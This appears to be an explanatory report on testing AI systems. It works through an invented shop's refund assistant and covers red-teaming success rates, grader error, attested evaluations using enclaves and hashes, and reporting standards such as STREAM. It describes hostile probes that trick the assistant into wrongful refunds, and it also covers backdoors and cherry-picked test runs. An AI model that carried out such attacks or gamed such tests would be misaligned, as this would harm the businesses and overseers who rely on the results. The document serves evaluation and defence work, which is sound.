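The averages hide large differences between challenges. On the challenge with the most users, 33% of manual efforts succeeded, compared with 27% of automated ones, though only about 2% of users automated it. On another, 56% of automated efforts succeeded and no manual ones did. The paper says automation has the advantage on tasks that reward systematic search, and that people sometimes did better where a creative idea was enough.

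Mulla and colleagues' speed figures are too inconsistent to help compare the two methods. They write that successful manual work was 5.2 times faster, but their medians, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 with automation, imply a factor of almost eight. They also give conflicting accounts of which kinds of challenge favour which method. Their success rates and attempt counts are more useful, though they only cover models from 2024 and early 2025.

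### When success rates can be compared

The Crucible figures compare many tries with few, a problem that also affects much of the research on attacks. Zhang and colleagues observe that red teaming has no standard definition of success. Srivastava and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of probes that produce a failure, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published rates usually measure the share of the attacker's goals that were achieved. If an attacker wants one forbidden answer and gets it on the fiftieth try, counting by goals gives one success out of one, while counting by probes gives one out of fifty.

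Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They illustrate the first condition with medicine, where nobody would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate.

They found something similar in a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if it was harmful. For the second, they graded a single response. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at only 1%, 392 tries give a 98% chance. The gap in reported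 success rates therefore doesn't show that the first method was better.

The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose three suppliers each offer the invented shop a refund assistant, and all three assistants get the same hostile probes.

| Assistant | How often a hostile probe works | Success rate, one try per probe | Success rate, ten tries per probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Every probe works 3% of the time | 3.0% | 26.3% |
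| Y | Every probe works 1% of the time | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Z | 5% of probes always work; the others never do | 5.0% | 5.0% |

X is easier to cheat than Y when both are tested with the same number of tries per probe. But if X's supplier reports results for one try and Y's supplier reports results for ten, the shop sees 3.0% for X and 9.6% for Y, and wrongly picks X.

Using equal numbers of tries would solve that problem, but it wouldn't settle the choice between X and Z. Z looks worse with one try, but X looks about five times as bad as Z with ten, because an attacker gains nothing by repeating attempts against Z. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect in their experiment. Some settings left the success rate for one try near 20% but raised the rate for the best of 49, because the chances of success had spread across more prompts.

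The right number of attempts to test depends on which attackers the shop is worried about. The first column of results is closer to what a customer who tells one lie and gives up would achieve, while the second is closer to what an organised fraudster who can keep trying all week would. Gray Swan labels the results of its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break within one attempt, so readers at least know how many attempts the figure covers.

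The second condition, accurate measurement, can fail even when everyone uses the same grader. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

*measured rate* = *T* × α + *F* × (1 − α),

where *T* is the share of real failures that the grader catches and *F* is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time. The grader is 80% accurate on each, yet on average it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. The first figure follows if it catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of acceptable responses. The second follows from 76% and 16%. A buyer would see a difference in safety where the only difference is in the grader's mistakes.

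Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which graders often misclassified a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a grader's accuracy separately for each system and, where the errors differ, correcting the rates statistically. They also found that such problems often can't be repaired afterwards without very detailed logs.

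Some comparisons are still useful despite this argument. The shop's comparison of versions A and B meets the first condition, because both are tested with the same probes and the same number of tries, but it could fail the second. If the new instructions make version B apologise at length before refusing, the grader may count the apologies as promises, and the repair will look less effective than it is. The sample for human checking should therefore include responses from both versions.

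### What each approach is fit to establish

Expert probing can establish that a failure exists. One double refund, recorded with the full exchange and the system state, proves that version A can pay twice, even without a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their criticism because its purpose is to supply examples and uncover unknown problems. Experts can also say how much damage a failure might do. However, the number of failures they find is a poor measure of how often customers would encounter them, because the experts were looking for failures.

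Automated testing can measure how often a defined failure occurs on a given set of probes, under stated conditions and as judged by a grader with known errors. If the probes, conditions and grader stay the same, it can also show whether a repair reduced the failure rate. The rate predicts how often real customers will encounter the failure only if the probes resemble what customers do and occur in similar proportions.

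Gray Swan combines human probing with automated testing by running public competitions in which people attack anonymous models, then using the attacks they invent in its tests. It has held 19 since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. Mulla and colleagues similarly recommend that people find promising ideas and software explore variations.

Their own data support that recommendation less than one might expect. Users who mixed manual and automated work on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. Some may have turned to software because they had already failed by hand, so the lower figure doesn't show that mixing is worse. The better reason to combine the approaches is that someone has to think of a story before software can repeat it.

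After the first run at the invented shop, the investigator reads the transcripts that look odd, regardless of how the grader scored them, and spends another day attacking version B. If that produces a new trick, such as the empty box, a model writes 50 variations of it and the hostile set grows to 2,050 probes. The old results for version A don't cover the new probes, so the shop has to run version A on them as well or report the results for the original 2,000 separately.

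## Attesting that a test was run and on which system

The manager who has to approve version B of the invented shop's assistant did not watch the tests. The record gives a failure rate on 2,000 hostile probes, but the manager can't tell from that number whether the staff ran the test as described or ran it several times and kept the best result. The manager also can't tell from it whether customers will get the assistant that the staff tested.

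Outsiders have the same problem with large developers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research which found that one leading company had tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and then published the top scorer. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that the model users reach under one name today may differ from the one they reach under that name tomorrow. Honest staff can also mix up two files of results or release the wrong version.

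### Hashes, signatures and isolated hardware

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single "fail" to "pass" gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. However, someone who alters the shop's results can also compute a new hash for the altered file, so the hash protects the results only if the reader gets the original hash from somewhere that person couldn't change it.

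A digital signature links the hash to a signer, who keeps one key private and publishes a matching one. Software signs the hash with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The contents may still be false, since the shop's staff could sign a made-up failure rate.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, reduces that risk by preventing staff from accessing the signing key. An enclave is an isolated area of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Trask and colleagues explain how it produces evidence. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives its signing key from them. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chip then signs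 a report containing these hashes, called measurements. The manufacturer's certificate lets anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

A reader checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. The report should also contain a random number the reader has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. A reader can't tell from a measurement alone which program it belongs to. Somebody has to rebuild the program from published source code and get an identical file, which is possible only if the developers have made the build reproducible.

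The reader still has to trust the chip maker, because the lowest layers of the chip's own software are closed. The measurements also have to cover everything that matters. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's protected virtual machine read unmeasured configuration tables when it started. An attacker could have used the tables to add fake devices and take messages or encryption keys from memory, and the attestation report would still have passed every check. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

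### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine these tools into a full procedure for testing a language model. They assume that the model's provider won't hand over its parameters, that the auditor won't show the provider the test, and that the computer belongs to somebody else. The procedure has six steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the test data.
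2. If the model is too large for the enclave, a separate enclave makes a compressed version by storing each parameter in fewer bits. It publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed models.
3. A fresh enclave starts, creates an encryption key and publishes a signed report of its software and that key. The provider and the auditor check the report, then encrypt the model and the test so that only this enclave can read them.
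4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either party's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The output is a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the audit code and data, and the result. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.
6. After release, the provider loads the model into another enclave, which compares its hash with the audited one and shuts down if they differ. Each user's answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

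The signed statement in step 5 is the core of the procedure. The paper's pseudocode mistakenly leaves the result out of the data that the chip signs, although the text includes it. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would let someone attach a different score to a genuine signature.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three existing tests, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic messages. The enclave was slow because it had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs language models. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

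The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the price on a plain processor with no enclave ($2.61) divided by the GPU price. At the prototype's speed, 3,000 replies of 200 tokens each would take the invented shop nearly four days and cost about $35. The same work would take 50 minutes and cost 72 cents on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

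Compression also changed the results. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a shorter input limit. The statement from step 2 proves that one model came from the other, but not that they behave alike. If a provider tests the compressed model and releases the full one, the test results therefore only approximate the released model's performance.

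Readers also have to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe, but then breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the model or the test. Their published protocol also omits some protections that a real service would need, including a defence against replayed messages.

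### A trial with a proprietary model

Some GPUs now support enclaves, and in August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial that used one. Outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that Google couldn't see, and without access to the model's parameters. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare hiding the prompts to keeping an exam paper from a student until the exam. One evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also brought its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

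Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google and the evaluators, cite a figure from NVIDIA, the GPU's maker, that puts the computing overhead below 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review had become the main obstacle. Each side needs to know that the other's hidden code won't send secrets out of the enclave. Their solution is to let a party black out part of its code if software confirms that the hidden part calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can use the network.

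Trask and colleagues report that the trial fell short of this design in several ways. Gemini's code relied on Google's own functions, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it or restrict it to the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

This last gap matters most for a verification record. Trask and colleagues argue that defeating an enclave would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude, which they have little reason to do. In this trial, however, the cloud provider also owned the model being tested, so it had an interest in the result. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can protect each other's secrets during a test, but weaker evidence that a sceptic could rely on the score. The US government is also interested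 in such methods, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on testing AI systems while models, data or tests stay confidential.

### Property cards, release gates and zero-knowledge proofs

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, start from the model card. Since a dishonest provider can write anything on a card, they have an enclave produce the entries. For accuracy, a script inside the enclave hashes the model and the test data, runs the test, and has the chip sign

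Sign(*h*(model), *h*(test data), accuracy).

Similar entries record how the provider trained the model and which answer the model gave to a particular input. A reader can link entries that share a model hash to learn that an answer came from a model with a known accuracy. Duddu and colleagues name two roots of trust: the chip maker, which vouches for the enclave, and an outside certifier, which vouches for whatever computation can't establish, such as the quality of the test data.

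Laminator handles only small models. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models on GPUs. Large datasets create a new difficulty because they stay on an unprotected disk, where an attacker could swap a record after the enclave checks it and before the program uses it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. It multiplies the hashes together, so the result is the same regardless of reading order, and includes each record's position number in its hash to detect shuffling of the file. It does not cover attacks by someone with physical access to the hardware.

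A release gate comes later, when somebody wants to put a model or other component into service. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that collects signed claims about a component's training data, code, scans and tests. Each claim contains the component's hash, so nobody can reuse the claim for a different file. The gate checks the signatures, scans the file, and then allows, quarantines or blocks it. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that could run hidden code when loaded, and the gate quarantines it.

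The gate doesn't repeat the tests, so it would accept a false claim with a valid signature unless a scan exposed it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning can't reliably detect a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. Their work is a position paper, and they haven't yet reported the experiments they plan.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. It is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain output, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs. A provider could use one to show that a model with a published hash gave a particular answer, while keeping the parameters private. These proofs are slow to produce. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan cites 2024 research in which a proof for one language model answer took about 13 minutes. At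 that rate, the invented shop's 3,000 probes would take about 27 days. Duddu and colleagues add that such proofs suit only some kinds of computation.

| Approach | What the evidence covers | Cost | Whom or what the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | A test result for an identified model, and later answers from that model | About 48 times the price of an ordinary GPU, in a prototype without one | The enclave's maker; the auditor and regulator who chose the test |
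| Laminator | Training, accuracy and answers of small models | At most 0.35% extra time for an evaluation | The chip maker; whoever certified the data |
| PAL\*M | The same for language models | 0.12% to 10.11% extra time for an evaluation | Intel and NVIDIA; whoever has physical access to the machine |
| Release gate | Signed claims about an exact file | Not yet measured | Everyone who signs a claim; the gate's operator |
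| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular model gave a particular answer | About 13 minutes per answer in 2024 | The mathematics and the software that applies it |

The percentages for Laminator and PAL\*M, which come from Asokan's slides, measure only the overhead of hashing and signing on a machine that already runs an enclave. The figure for Attestable Audits isn't comparable because it also includes the overhead of the enclave itself and of running without a GPU. For a developer that already uses GPUs with enclaves, attesting an evaluation now seems to add little overhead. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for a few disputed answers than for a whole test.

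### Matching the tested system to the released one

Versions A and B of the invented shop's system contain the same model, so the model's hash would not help the manager tell them apart. The shop needs a hash that covers the whole system state. Its programmer can list the instructions, tools, permissions, settings and refund-checking step, record a hash for each, and sign the hash of the list. The shop's release software can then block any configuration whose hash differs from the tested one's, like a small version of Tan and colleagues' gate.

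The shop can't hash the language model because it runs on a supplier's computers, so the record can only give the supplier's name and version number for it. If the supplier changes the model without changing either, every hash that the shop holds will still match. The record should state that the shop relied on the supplier to identify this part of the system.

Tang's proposal would close this gap in three stages. First, developers would include a hash of each released model in its name and run the model so that the same input always gives the same output, which would let others replay a test. Second, they would run the tests for a system card inside an enclave that records full transcripts and hashes of the inputs. Third, they would place an identical copy of the model in escrow, to be opened on terms fixed in advance, such as when public models are ahead of it on every tracked risk. Anyone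 could then repeat the original tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the escrowed model had produced particular outputs.

Tang's post is a short outline that leaves open who would hold the escrowed copy. Exact replay would also require developers to change how they run their models, since responses normally vary from run to run. Developers have a reason to report tests honestly if they know outsiders will one day repeat them, but the repeat may come years after customers began using the model. The enclave's record is therefore the useful part for a decision about release.

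### An unaltered file, a complete set of runs and a good test

*From Declaration to Detection*, a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog (2026), describes a public library of probes that test what AI systems reveal about their own values and development. For each probe, the record keeps the raw response, its SHA-256 hash and, separately, a human rater's verdict. The system under test may never rate itself. A reader can use the hash to detect a changed response, provided that someone outside the project has kept a copy of the original hash. A signature would also let the reader confirm who issued the record.

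Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the record includes every run. If version B fails each hostile probe 1% of the time, a run of 2,000 probes gives 20 failures on average. If the shop's staff ran the test 27 times and kept only the best run, they would typically report about 12 failures, a rate of 0.6%, in an unaltered file with a valid signature.

Guarding against this takes a log designed for the purpose. The usual method is to include the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

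*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

Deleting run 14 then breaks the link to run 15, but cutting off the end of the log or never logging a run breaks no link. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, discuss such gaps in a log of AI agents' actions built by their company, Aurite AI. They hold that an exported log must be labeled with the period it covers and whether it is complete, and that it must be marked incomplete by default when the software can't tell. They report that they got this wrong at first. They also concede that an operator who controls both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the whole history, and that only someone with an earlier copy could prove it.

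The invented shop could therefore log each run before it starts, with the hashes of the system and the probes, and send the latest hash to an outsider every day. It would then have to explain any run that started but never finished. Attestable Audits offers part of this protection, because the enclave publishes a report when it starts. That report doesn't identify the model, though, so an outsider could see that someone had abandoned a run, but not which model they were testing. In the Google trial, whichever party hosted the enclave could switch it off.

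Even a perfect log can't show tests that the staff ran elsewhere. Keeping the probes secret from the developer helps, because the developer then can't rehearse them. The shop wrote its own probes, so it can rehearse as often as it likes. To convince a sceptic, it would need an outsider to write new probes and run them on the final version.

People have to judge whether the test was a good one. An enclave will sign the results of the 2,000 probes even if none of them covers a customer who returns an empty box, and the signature will be just as valid if the grader counts apologies as promises. Even a well-chosen test is limited evidence of how a system will behave in use, and attestation doesn't change that.

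The Cloud Security Alliance's first published comparison probably contains a wrong verdict in an intact record. Google's Gemini identified itself as "Gemini 3 Flash", released in December 2025. The rater called this a fabrication, saying no Gemini 3 had been publicly released. But Google had launched Gemini 3, as VentureBeat reported, so the rater probably marked down a correct answer. The hash could not have prevented this mistake. However, the record keeps the original response separate from the verdict, so a later reader can find the error and correct the score.

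## Reporting probe results

The invented shop ran the same 2,000 hostile probes on both versions of its refund assistant. Version A failed 30 of them and version B failed none. A manager who sees only these counts can't tell what the probes tried, how the shop counted failures or how far the result would hold for other dishonest customers. Even if the log of runs is honest and complete, the manager needs someone to write that information next to the results.

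### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give a detailed list of what developers should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

Version 1 of the standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, so a report on a software-graded test with a human comparison needs to meet 23. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for a more complete account. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report that misses full marks on any criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests independently. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer must include the human scores on a test even if another paper already gives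 them.

The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to suit red teaming as well, but they don't consider them sufficient for it. The same goes for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guide for those studies, open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

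STREAM also judges only the reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Merck and Volkswagen scandals, among others, as warnings. Merck obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years, which a strict reporting standard is meant to prevent. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests themselves, so even a clear report of the results would have misled readers.

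### Relevance, construction and grading

A test score may have little to do with real danger. STREAM's criteria on threat relevance therefore require the developer to state who might misuse the model, how they would do it, and which of the model's abilities would help them, and to explain why the test measures that ability. The report must also include a sample question and state whether it is typical, since one easy example could mislead readers about the whole test.

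The developer must then explain which scores would count as evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before seeing the results. In the paper's fictional example, a developer decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that it has them, because the questions are multiple choice and probably much easier than real laboratory work.

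Before testing, the invented shop writes down that it won't release a version that fails more than 0.5% of the hostile probes, which is ten failures in 2,000. Version A is well over the limit. If the shop had set the limit after seeing the results, it could have chosen 2% and released version A.

The criteria on test construction and grading make it harder to change a test without readers noticing. A developer that used 50 questions from a set of 500 must explain how it picked them and describe any departure from the test designer's method. For its o3 model, for instance, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who didn't know about it would wrongly compare the score with results from the multiple-choice version.

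For human graders, the report gives their number and qualifications, how they settled disagreements and whether they knew which answers came from a model. For an AI grader, it names the model, describes the instructions and states whether anyone compared its verdicts with people's. Naming the model matters partly because researchers have found that AI graders favour answers from their own model family.

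The report should also measure how far graders agree, and a plain percentage is a poor measure when failures are rare. Suppose a person and the shop's AI grader each flag 30 of 2,000 replies, but only ten of the flagged replies are the same. They agree on 98% of the replies, although two graders who each flagged 30 at random would agree on about 97%. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that McCaslin and colleagues suggest, corrects for agreement by chance:

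κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.9705) / (1 − 0.9705) ≈ 0.32.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so a manager who saw 0.32 would know that the grader needs work.

### Elicitation and test conditions

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because nobody tried hard enough to bring the ability out. STREAM's elicitation criteria are meant to let readers tell which. A report that follows them identifies the exact model version, the active safeguards and any attempt to get round them, and describes the prompts, tools and limits on time and answer length. A developer that tested only an earlier version has to estimate how that version's abilities differ from those of the released one.

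McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, raised scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. The effect of safeguards is harder to predict. In one of OpenAI's reports, a model with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals also makes a model less capable.

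Test conditions can change a score substantially. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Both figures are correct. The first is better evidence of what the model can do when somebody fits the setup to it, and the second is better for comparison with other models' standard scores. A rival that scored 80% on the standard setup would appear 20 points behind Astra or almost ten points ahead, depending on which Astra score it was compared with.

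The same thing could happen in the invented shop without any dishonesty. If a cautious programmer had switched off version A's permission to issue refunds for the test, the program that checks for wrongful payments would have found none. Version A would have seemed as safe with money as version B, and the manager could have learned why only from a line about permissions.

### Results and comparisons

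STREAM's performance criteria call for the statistics that best represent the results, usually the average and the maximum, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. This keeps a developer from publishing only one flattering number. The maximum matters for dangerous abilities because a single harmful answer may be enough to cause harm. The criteria also call for results under other conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or a statement that the developer didn't try any.

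The paper's fictional figures show how much a model's score can change with the test conditions. The model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work. With more time, longer answers and the best of five tries, it reaches 63.7%. Human experts average 62% in another sample entry, so the model is well below them in the first two results and slightly above them in the third.

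STREAM's baseline criteria cover the comparison with human performance. Developers sometimes write that a model scored above the human average without saying who the humans were. Under STREAM, developers report how many people took the test, what expertise they had, how the developer recruited them, and how much time, help and incentive they had. Experts who are rushed or bored will score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

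Where a human comparison would cost too much or give readers little information, the developer explains why and offers an alternative. Comparing a model with earlier models costs little, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last while the series as a whole passes a level that ought to cause concern.

The invented shop has no human baseline. At three minutes a conversation, its staff would need 100 hours to answer the 2,000 hostile probes themselves. The shop instead compares version B with version A, which shows the manager that B is better than a version the shop had already rejected. The 0.5% limit is more useful here because it stays the same when the versions change.

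### From results to a conclusion

The criteria on interpretation are meant to prevent a developer from reporting scores and then declaring the model safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. The report states the conclusion, the tests it is based on and the results that would have changed it. It also states whether the developer had registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider.

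A less common requirement is that the developer state how long its safety staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues cite press reports of releases in which safety staff had only days or hours. The developer also predicts how much better prompting and tools might raise the model's performance over the next three to six months. If anyone will be able to download the model, the developer adds a second forecast for the next 12 to 24 months.

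Finally, the report describes serious disagreements. In the fictional example, three of a safety team's eight members dispute the risk rating. One of them wants another four to six weeks of red teaming, and an outside panel backs the majority by two votes to one. Readers learn more from this dispute than from the rating alone because it shows where the evidence is weakest. At the invented shop, the fraud investigator thinks 40 dishonest stories are too few to support a release, and the manager should see that objection next to the result.

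### Details too dangerous to publish

Some of this information would help the people the tests are meant to guard against. McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how difficult it is. Their example is a request for a way to modify a pathogen, with the pathogen, the gene and every step of the procedure hidden. Readers can still see that a good answer needs four detailed steps and about 600 words to describe them.

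If a developer must leave details out entirely, it can show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement about them in the report. A developer that does this loses no marks for the omission. For example, if a developer can't prove how hard it tried to break its own safeguards without describing the attacks, the third party can read the descriptions and vouch for the effort.

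The value of such a statement depends on its wording. "We have received the list of attacks" establishes that a list exists. "We read all 47 attacks and consider them a serious attempt by the standards of our own testers" gives the reader a judgement and a named party to hold responsible for it. The record should therefore state what the witness saw, what they were asked to judge, and who paid them.

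*What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It starts from a presumption of openness, in proportion to the system's risk. It recommends that evaluators share at least the test's purpose and method, the system's version and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. It also advises them to think carefully before releasing dangerous test questions, attacks that work, and test sets that developers might train on.

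How much to release then depends on the audience. The last column applies the advice to the invented shop.

| Audience | What ISED recommends | In the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the result, without anything that would help an attacker | The failure rates, the method and one harmless sample story |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers | More sensitive material, under suitable controls | All 40 stories, for a fraud specialist at the shop's payment company |
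| Developers or owners of the system | Detailed findings, including weaknesses, so that they can repair them | Every transcript, for the programmer who maintains the assistant |

When evaluators keep a dangerous set of questions private, ISED proposes that they explain how they created and checked it, and possibly publish made-up examples. For sets whose only risk is ending up in training data, it proposes releasing one part and withholding the rest. If a model does much better on the public part, those questions were probably in its training data. The withheld part has to be large, because a developer can use the released questions to generate many similar ones for training.

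The two approaches complement each other. A developer who follows only the Canadian advice decides alone what is too dangerous to publish, and might be tempted to withhold anything embarrassing as well. STREAM's witness helps prevent this, at least where the witness is free to object.

### NIST's reporting practices

Researchers wrote STREAM, and developers can choose whether to follow it. The US government's advice is also voluntary, but it covers more kinds of test. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The draft is for technical staff who test language models and agents, and it covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The announcement still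 presents it as an initial public draft.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, describes the reporting practices. Evaluators should quantify the uncertainty of their results, and the draft distinguishes uncertainty from variation in a model's answers to the same question from uncertainty due to the selection of questions. It also warns that the statistics may miss other influences, such as prompt format. Evaluators should include qualifications with their claims and consider publishing results for each question as well as the total. The draft calls releasing full transcripts an emerging practice.

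The Princeton researchers support all this but think it focuses too much on average scores. They ran 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability, measured by such things as whether an agent does the same thing twice, improved only marginally. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary and drawn from a limited set of benchmarks, and the measures they recommend are their own. Still, their customer service results are directly relevant to the invented shop, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The researchers found this only by going through transcripts.

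They also want reports to show how bad the failures were. An assistant that wrongly refunds thirty $10 orders has the same failure rate as one that wrongly refunds thirty $1,000 orders. The shop's record should give the amounts, particularly since version B pays refunds without asking a person. The Princeton University researchers point out that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist an employee but not to act alone.

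ISED expects evaluators to use standard report templates more often and points to one from CAISI, but says templates must stay flexible because rigid ones may encourage developers to game them. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, gives some idea of an official layout. It has one section on the report's scope and sources, followed by sections on particular subjects, including how well the safeguards work. Appendices contain the full results, descriptions of the benchmarks and the test setup. The list of sources separates CAISI's own tests from results the developer reported, as any record that includes other people's evidence should.

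### How certain the shop's numbers are

Version A failed 30 of 2,000 probes, or 1.5%. Another 2,000 probes of the same kind would probably not produce exactly 30 failures, so the record also needs a confidence interval, a range of underlying failure rates that fit the result reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson formula, a common choice when rates are low, is

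(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.015, *n* = 2,000 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.1%, all of which is above the shop's limit.

Scores from smaller tests are much less certain. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may not be better. ISED describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions. That is slightly too optimistic, because the repeat would have its own random error and would fall outside the range more than one time in twenty.

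Version B's result needs a different calculation. No failures in 2,000 probes doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is *p* and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* probes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.15%.

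The bound is approximately 3 divided by *n*. If 10,000 dishonest customers made attempts like these and the success rate equaled the bound, about 15 would succeed.

The shop's probes aren't independent, because each of the 40 stories appears in 50 versions. If the assistant sees through a lie about a lost parcel, it will probably still see through it when the parcel contains a different product. If all versions of a story succeed or fail together, the effective size of the test is 40.

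| Independent attempts | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|
| 2,000 (every probe counts separately) | 0.15% |
| 100 (if the shop had used 100 stories) | 3.0% |
| 40 (the shop's actual number of stories) | 7.2% |

The right figure for version B is somewhere between those in the first and last rows, and a record that gives only 0.15% overstates what is known. The investigator's complaint about the number of stories is statistical as well as professional.

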